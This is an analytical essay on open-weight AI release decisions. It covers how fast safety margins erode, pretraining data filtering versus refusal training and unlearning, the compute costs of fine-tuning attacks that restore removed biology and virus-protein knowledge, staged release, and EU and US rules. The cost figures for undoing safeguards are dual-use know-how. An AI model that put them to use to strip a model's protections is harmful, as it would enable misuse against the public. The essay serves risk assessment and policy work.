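The break may partly reflect how OpenAI made the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. Another criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make their general progress look faster than it was. Ivanov found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference to the results for open-weight models, but OpenAI's models may differ.

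Others accept the measurement but expect the pace to be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But a burst of delayed progress still uses up a safety margin, as a lasting acceleration does. If a company makes two years of progress in six months, its yearly average will look normal even though the margin runs out early.

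Techkoll reports that the acceleration has no matching break in test results, either on the ECI or on METR's own capability index. One possible explanation, from a METR research note, is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Improvement in that skill can raise test scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. A safety margin measured in loss may therefore run out at a different time from one measured in capability, and a developer that tracks only one could miss the other running out.

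OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on RL, so a limit on loss alone would allow post-training to continue. If Ivanov's estimate applies to closed models, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

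Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company later broke the limit, or the methods leaked, models could improve very quickly. A safety margin based on the slow progress under the limit would then be too small.

Faster pretraining can affect weights that a developer has already published only indirectly, because their pretraining loss is fixed. Better models can write better worked solutions for older ones to learn from, and can do more of the work of training them. AI can also speed up the search for new methods. Mowshowitz summarizes the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March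 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to his summary, more than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI's contribution to research.

If post-training gains sped up by the same amount, a margin that would have lasted 18 months would last nine, or between six and 14 across METR's range. (Doubling the speed means squaring *g*, so 2.5 becomes 6.25.) The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that still receives new entries. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, as did progress in Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, each speedup was a one-time boost from large-scale RL on reasoning.

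The explanation matters because a single boost would leave *g* higher but steady, while AI-assisted research could make it keep rising. Suppose *g* starts at 2.5 and the speed of progress doubles every year. A margin of 4 then lasts 12 months instead of 18, and a margin of 16 lasts about 20 months instead of 36. Acceleration shortens the wider margin's duration by a larger proportion because more of that duration would have fallen in the later years, when progress is faster.

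Outsiders can't easily tell which case they are in. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That purpose is reasonable, because details of a faster training method would help others use it. But an open-weight developer would need the same evidence to estimate how fast its own margin will shrink.

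That developer has to choose *M* once, for weights that people may use for many years. At *g* = 2.5, the margin would have to be about 98 to last even five years, not counting any allowance for what the testers missed, and no fixed margin lasts indefinitely while methods keep improving.

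## Can the capability be kept out of the weights?

Developers can partly keep a hazardous capability out of a model by removing text about it from the pretraining data. This filtering works best for specialized factual knowledge, and its effects can withstand far more later training than safeguards added after pretraining. It doesn't make a model permanently safe, because outsiders can supply the missing material. The longest published attacks on filtered models have cost no more than about $200 in computing.

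If a model never learned a skill, an outsider has to teach it the skill rather than elicit it. In the experiments that measured learning in bits, teaching took orders of magnitude more information than elicitation. It is also easier to estimate how much training an outsider would need, because an assessor can train the model on the missing material and record the amount. Elicitation is harder to estimate because a prompt the assessor hasn't tried might be enough to bring out a latent skill.

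### Why refusal and unlearning are fragile

Most safeguards, including refusal training and unlearning, act on a model that has already learned the hazardous material. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a few steps of fine-tuning can undo both.

The likely reason is that the knowledge is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's skills and leaves the skills in place. A method called TAR trains a model to resist hostile fine-tuning, and its inventors reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. In later tests cited in *Deep Ignorance*, TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities.

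In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared unlearning with filtering. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical articles each model needed before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the filtered models needed more text than the unlearned model, but how much more depended heavily on the filtering method. A model trained with whole medical documents removed needed about 1.5 times as much, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much.

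### *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues ran a larger test on a subject closer to the real concern. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the filtered models to lack the knowledge needed for WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. The second stage used a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove, so a notice about covering your cough could stay even if it mentioned pathogens. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

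The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the higher-quality documents saved for the end of training. The weaker version used the classifier on the final documents and removed about 5% of them.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would get 25%. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't list the possible answers in the question. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably fall.

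The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Che and colleagues had needed no more than 16 steps to recover much of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The filtered models improved, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that they remained well below the unfiltered model. Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

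Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a nonexpert could easily answer after reading the summary of a certain scientific paper, but not otherwise. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. This is a serious gap for models that can search the web, since they can look up some of the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model kept it from answering even when the prompt contained the answer, but that protection failed once the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

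### What happens when a filter misses half the data

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company reused a filter for hazardous content from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse, the two performed about equally well at biology, although the researchers had expected gpt-oss to do worse because of the cut.

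This comparison provides little evidence about thorough filtering, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the data that remains. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and code, plus small collections about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one test, only half of the training data had labels, so the filter missed about half of what it should have removed. The filtered models predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

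Wallace and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss result may also be good news, because it could mean attackers would gain little from quickly pretraining the model on more biology. That may be true of the ordinary biology in the halved datasets, but it is less clear for the documents that the hazard filter removed altogether.

### Protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled test, on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, used ESM-2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The broadest filter removed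 every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

The filters mainly affected the proteins they targeted. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. As models trained on unfiltered data grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation with the measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. When the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

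Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows the compute and money needed to bring models trained with the broadest filter back to the unfiltered models' level at predicting viral sequences. An exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations, and the costs assume the researchers' rate of $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Parameters | Computing for full recovery | Approximate cost |
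|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

Even the most compute-intensive recovery used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. It slightly reduced performance on nonviral proteins, which would hardly matter to an attacker interested in viruses.

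Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. More than three-quarters of the measured loss in sequence prediction came from one family of viruses. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill relates to the ability to cause harm.

A filter can also leave more in a model than its ordinary output suggests. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that researchers could still use Evo 2's internal activity to predict some properties of viruses about as well as they could with a model trained without such a filter. They didn't have to fine-tune Evo 2, so at least part of that capability was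 latent in the model.

### Why facts are easier to filter than programming

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because the relevant facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. A model can insult someone using words it learned from harmless sources, but it can't easily guess the result of an obscure experiment.

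A developer could remove every document about hacking from the training data and still have a model that understands how software works, because it would have learned that from ordinary code, manuals and discussions of bugs. Much of the skill needed to find a security flaw is also needed to fix one. Removing enough code to keep the model from learning these skills would ruin it as a programming assistant, which is one of the main uses of such models.

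An attacker could then use further training to fill in what was missing, without needing the documents that the developer removed. RL can combine skills that a model already has into solutions it almost never produced before, and hacking exercises suit RL because software can check whether an attack worked. The gpt-oss study also found that the model failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, not because it lacked security knowledge. Filtering out security text would do little to prevent improvement in that broader skill.

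Roland and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at predicting cybersecurity papers and Lisp code. However, the ability to predict security papers is much easier to isolate than the ability to break into a computer, and Lisp is rare enough that a developer can remove it without removing programming skill in general. The researchers acknowledge that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate the two.

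### Larger models

Filtering generally has a greater effect on larger models, because they would have learned more from the missing data. Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained without medical words and phrases, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Roland and colleagues also found that the effect of filtering grew with model size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

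The evidence on recovery is harder to compare. In the protein study, larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning but had further to catch up, so they needed more tokens overall. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found no such increase in language models. After document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, and one with about 1 billion needed 100,000. But each token takes about nine times as much computing in the larger model, so the total computing still rose about sevenfold.

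Rathi and Radford report that recovery takes a smaller share of the original pretraining compute as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it takes a larger share of the pretraining tokens. Part of this difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. When pretraining data grows with model size, a fixed amount of fine-tuning makes up a shrinking share of the total.

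An attacker cares about the total cost, which rose with model size in both the protein models and Glarou and Jaggi's language models. Between the protein models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, recovery in a model 100 times larger would cost about $4,700 to $7,900. This suggests that size alone wouldn't make the computing too expensive for a small group, but it is a long extrapolation from two points, and a language model might behave differently.

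### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the figure at about $200, close to the combined cost of all four of the researchers' fine-tuning runs. Neither figure covers full recovery, because the filtered models were still behind when the attack stopped. In the 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

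They think data may be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection could be harder to assemble because it would require rare expertise. This argument is weaker for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the models or the data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that expertise in training is also becoming less of a barrier.

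Developers can try to make a capability harder to acquire later by combining data filtering with training against the removed data. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training text, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

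Even with this 20-fold increase, however, 2.09 million tokens would cost only about four cents for a model that small, at the prices in the protein study. The target was also fairly easy, since a model may get better at predicting medical articles by learning how they are written before it can answer medical questions. On medical questions, the new method's advantage over removing individual words and phrases had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

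No filter can make recovery cost more than training a similar model from scratch. Pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack, so if the attack costs $50, repeating the pretraining would cost about $90,000. That limit falls as chips and training methods improve. According to the essay on tamper resistance, recovery would have to cost about $27,000 today to stay above $10,000 for three years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, and about $740,000 if they fall by a factor of 4.2. No filter could achieve the higher figure for a model that costs $90,000 to train.

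### What an assessor can measure

A low score leaves the assessor guessing how much better an ordinary model could do, but with a filtered model, the assessor can measure how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Suppose the threshold is 50 questions out of 100, a filtered model answers 20 correctly, and an unfiltered copy answers 60. The assessor fine-tunes the filtered model on increasing amounts of the missing material and records how much training it needs to reach 50.

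That cost is an upper limit, because someone may find a cheaper way to reach the threshold. If the attack fails, the assessor knows only that this method needs a larger budget. The assessor should therefore also test the model with relevant documents in the prompt and a search tool, with and without fine-tuning. The cost of the data should be estimated separately, because an attacker who already has the right documents would pay only for the computing.

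Training an unfiltered copy for comparison would double the cost of pretraining, which few developers would accept for a large model. A possible alternative is GRAM, a method from Roland and colleagues that adds small removable modules to a model during pretraining and directs most of what it learns about a hazardous subject into one of them. The complete model performs much like an unfiltered one, and in models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing the module worked about as well as filtering. A developer could keep the complete version for testing and publish the version without the module. The researchers haven't tested how post-training would affect the separation between the module and the rest of the model.

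The measured cost of recovery is useful only when compared with what an attacker could afford. Full recovery took $79 of computing, which wouldn't deter even an amateur, so an assessor should rate the 3-billion-parameter protein model as if it had no filter, unless the missing data is also hard to get. The case for relying on filtering is stronger for the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, but it depends mainly on the right documents being hard to collect, and nobody has measured how good those documents would need to be.

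## How should a release be decided when the ceiling is unknown?

A developer can't know everything people will eventually get a model to do, so it needs a way to decide on release that still works when it underestimates the model's capabilities. Comparing the model with those already public is the easiest method, but it can miss a steady rise in danger. A fixed limit is safer but more burdensome, while a staged release lets the developer find some of its mistakes while it can still correct them. European and US law leaves most of this decision to the developer, and the small amount of training that brings out latent capabilities falls far below the compute thresholds that create new legal duties.

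### Comparing with models already public

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that from models and tools people already have. If attackers can download an equally capable model, another one should make little difference to them. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little about the model after publishing the weights. That lack of control is also a good reason to worry about how dangerous the model is in itself.

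A fair comparison puts equal effort into drawing out each model's capabilities, but OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss to estimate its worst case, not the rival open models. Suppose a new model solves 34 hacking tasks as released and 46 after fine-tuning, while the best public model solves 32 as released. The new model's real lead depends on how many more tasks the public model would solve after similar fine-tuning.

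| Public model's score after fine-tuning | Lead with neither fine-tuned | Lead with only the new model fine-tuned | Lead with both fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 34 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

Fine-tuning only the new model overstates its lead in both rows, which is the safer mistake. Comparing the models without fine-tuning either one understates the lead by 10 tasks in the second row, where the public model has little latent capability left to bring out. A developer that compares only published scores can't tell which row matches its situation.

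The result also depends on what counts as already available. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a generous estimate of what attackers could get from that closed model by evading its safeguards. But OpenAI can strengthen those safeguards or withdraw o3, while it can't recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded. The existence of a closed model is therefore a weak argument for releasing an open one of similar strength.

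Two models with the same score may differ in how easy they are to misuse. Wallace and colleagues mention factors such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful skills easier to use. The company says that finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient".

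A more serious problem is that small gains in capability add up. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could bring the frontier to a high or critical level without any single release making a clear jump. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks, the best public model solves 32, and developers regard a lead of four tasks as negligible. After five releases that each add four tasks, the best public model solves 52, yet every developer could truthfully report that its model added almost nothing. Developers might not notice the individual gains, since some of OpenAI's tests had confidence intervals several percentage points wide.

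Later improvements in elicitation speed up this drift but don't affect the comparison. If someone publishes a scaffold that adds eight tasks to every model's score, the third model in the series goes from 44 tasks to 52, but the leads stay the same.

### Holding to a fixed limit

An absolute threshold stops the drift because it doesn't move when a rival releases a model. In the example, the fifth developer would have to keep its weights private even though a public model already solves 48 tasks. With a safety margin for latent capabilities, the fourth would probably have to do the same.

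Some thresholds that look absolute still depend on a comparison with existing tools. As Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's High threshold in biology, a model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats. If novices can already get that help from a public model, a company could argue that a new model of the same strength adds little and so falls below High. A developer can rule out this argument by fixing the baseline, for example at what novices could do with the open models of January 2025.

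Crossing a threshold also has harsher consequences for an open-weight model. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High in biology in July 2025 but still released it with extra safeguards. Such safeguards don't hold once the weights are public, so the threshold effectively bans releasing an open-weight model unless the developer can keep the skill out of the weights. The ban may eventually cover many models, because Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

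If an equivalent model is already public, withholding another gives up its benefits and prevents little harm, so a developer that looks only at its own release has a reasonable case for publishing. But if every developer reasons this way, together they cause the drift that the threshold was supposed to stop. Thresholds work best when the leading developers share them, which is difficult across borders. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the American testing framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models.

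Better defenses are a sounder reason to raise a threshold than a rival's release. Once software makers have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, a model with the same score can do less harm. Thinking Machines therefore expects that some models a developer holds back today will become safer to publish later. A developer that still wants to use marginal comparisons can also compare its model with what was public on a fixed baseline date. The fifth developer in the series would then have to report that its model leads the original public model by 20 tasks, as well as the latest by four.

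### What open weights are worth

Open weights help people who can't or don't want to depend on a model's developer. Banks, retailers and software companies like being able to host a model privately and control its cost and where their data goes, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, training expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Governments also have an interest in openness, and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) shows that it has support among senior American security officials.

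Open release also benefits safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier. Most published experiments on latent capability also used open models, such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Without these models, outsiders would know much less about how far test scores can understate what a model can do.

The balance is harder to judge for computer security. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Defenders could use such a model to fix flaws before attackers found them, but attackers could use it against the many systems whose owners are slow to install updates. Open models have already done serious harm in another area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators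 have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The relevant benefit of releasing a model's weights is what they add to access through the developer's own service. A researcher who needs to examine the model's internals gains a great deal from the weights, but a company that only wants its code checked for flaws may gain very little, because it can use the developer's service instead.

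### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and watches what happens. Thinking Machines describes a path from a service for a limited group, to monitored access for the public, and eventually to open weights. It places hosted fine-tuning between the service and the open weights. In this stage, customers train the model on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, but the argument for it is good.

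Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful for finding latent capabilities because vetted researchers can train the model while the developer can still decide not to release it openly. People who can only send prompts won't discover capabilities that a few dozen training examples would bring out, so a year without incidents on a prompt-only service is weak evidence about what will happen once anyone can train the model.

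Vetted defenders can use the same period to prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines compares this to privately telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can issue a fix before the flaw becomes public.

How much a stage is worth depends on the chance of learning something from it. Let *q* be the probability that the model has a hidden hazardous skill, *d* the probability that the stage would reveal it, and *H* the net harm of publishing a model with that skill. Leaving aside the time it gives defenders, the stage is worthwhile if

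*q* × *d* × *H* > the cost of the delay.

If *q* is 20%, *d* is 50% and *H* is 100 units, the stage prevents 10 units of harm on average. If users can only send prompts and *d* is 5%, it prevents one unit, and the loss from even a short delay might be larger.

Patient attackers keep *d* low, because someone who expects to download the weights in six months has no reason to try out a harmful plan on a monitored service first. The developer can't count on seeing misuse, so it has to ask people to look for the worst case. Casper and colleagues add that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step toward open weights will typically not want to restrict the training data, since it wants to see realistic misuse. Customers then have little reason to disguise what they are doing. But the developer could end up running a dangerous model for a stranger, so leaving the data unrestricted seems sensible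 only if users are vetted or the developer tests each fine-tuned model before anyone can use it.

Other halfway arrangements are less practical. A developer could split a model between its own servers and the user's computer, but Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and the traffic between the two parts slows the model. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in gpt-oss-120b.

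Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process, and plans to publish more detailed criteria. Those criteria matter because a developer that hasn't decided what would make it stop may publish the weights on schedule.

### Testing again after release

If a retest reveals a dangerous skill, the developer of a closed model can restrict access, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and help them prepare. It can tell software makers which kinds of flaws the model now finds, and they can run the model on their own code. In biology a warning is less useful, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a program. In either field, the developer should consider the result before releasing a successor, which may well have the same skill.

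Retesting only the original weights would miss some of what people are using. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules. Researchers have developed methods for identifying which model another one came from using the weights alone. These could help testers find the popular descendants of a release and test them too.

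Governments have limited options at this point. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper and three coauthors consider the role of distributors as well as developers and governments. A hosting site, for example, could stop offering a version that a retest has shown to be dangerous.

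### How the law treats modified models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to fulfil duties such as documentation. Someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

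Some elicitation takes far less compute than these amounts. At an H100's top speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, the 6.9 GPU-hours of training in *s1* come to at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations. The table uses the lower of the two fallback figures to compare this run with two more demanding cases.

| Training after release | Amount used | One-third criterion | Share of criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
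| Reasoning training in *s1* | 2.5 × 10^19 operations | 3.3 × 10^22 operations | 0.07% |
| 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million tokens | 183 billion tokens | 0.2% |
| $1 million of further training on gpt-oss-120b | 333,000 to 400,000 H100-hours | 700,000 H100-hours | 48% to 57% |

Even the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study could spend $1 million and stay below the threshold. Better prompts and scaffolding, including the method that gpt-oss-120b used to reach a gold-medal score, don't count toward it because they involve no training.

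Since compute is only an indication of whether a change is significant, regulators might in principle count a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. The European Commission describes the rule more narrowly in its *General FAQ*, where it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

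The high threshold exempts the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and criminals would ignore the obligations anyway. The gap it leaves matters more for legitimate companies that publish the models they train. METR's hypothetical biology start-up could spend $1.7 million retraining gpt-oss and release the result without meeting the criterion for becoming a provider. If it did become a provider, its duties would cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The original developer's duties are not limited in this way, because any further training it does, before or after release, belongs to the life cycle of the same model.

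California counts compute differently. Its SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 9.8 × 10^25 operations in the original run would cross the threshold after another 3 × 10^24, but the *s1* training would add only one four-millionth of the threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law also applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, which probably excludes someone who adds a little training to another company's model.

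The California law's threshold of 10^26 operations excludes some important open models. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which at full speed would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The law still covers OpenAI because of its larger models. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a company-wide plan for catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these risks as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

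An earlier California bill, SB 1047, directly addressed modified models but never became law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the bill's threshold for original models, which is close to the European threshold of one third and similarly far above the compute used in low-compute elicitation.

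### The American review

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up the US government's pre-release review, which is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not address people modifying a model later.

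In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the resulting framework would exclude open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework defines covered models as closed-source and specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. About a week later, PYMNTS relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach frontier-level capability. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

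If the exemption stands, the government will review closed models, whose developers can still fix mistakes after release, and skip open ones, for which a test before release is the last chance to catch them. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, though their lower capability is one argument for the exemption. Another argument is about competition. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear safety frameworks will entrench closed models by giving them government approval. That concern would apply more to a licensing system than to a voluntary test of the few open models near the frontier.

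### The measurements that would help most

The most useful measurement for a release decision would be how much money and data it takes to bring a model up to the threshold. Suppose two models each solve 30 hacking tasks as released. One reaches 50 after $300 of computing and 200 training examples, while the other needs $40,000 and 20,000 examples. Their published scores are identical, but the first is much more dangerous to release. If developers measured the best public models in the same way, they could also fairly compare how much risk a new release would add.

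Casper and colleagues explain why nobody can look up how much capability a model could gain from modification. Researchers have no standard procedure for testing modified models, and they report their attacks in tokens, steps, compute or effort, which makes the results hard to compare. Settings such as the learning rate can change the outcome, and most tests cover only fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also say that the large gains models sometimes make from a little extra training are poorly understood for open-weight models.

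The cost estimate also has to include the data an attacker needs. If that data is easy to get, a developer should assume that nearly anyone can repeat a $50 attack. If it is hard to get, some releases are safer than they appear from the price of computing alone. Casper and colleagues found no direct test of how well large models with filtered training data do with a search engine, compared with models that already know the subject.

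Someone other than the developer should make these measurements. Researchers who develop defenses against harmful fine-tuning often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In attacks by other researchers, the most durable defense of this kind that Casper and colleagues could find lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.
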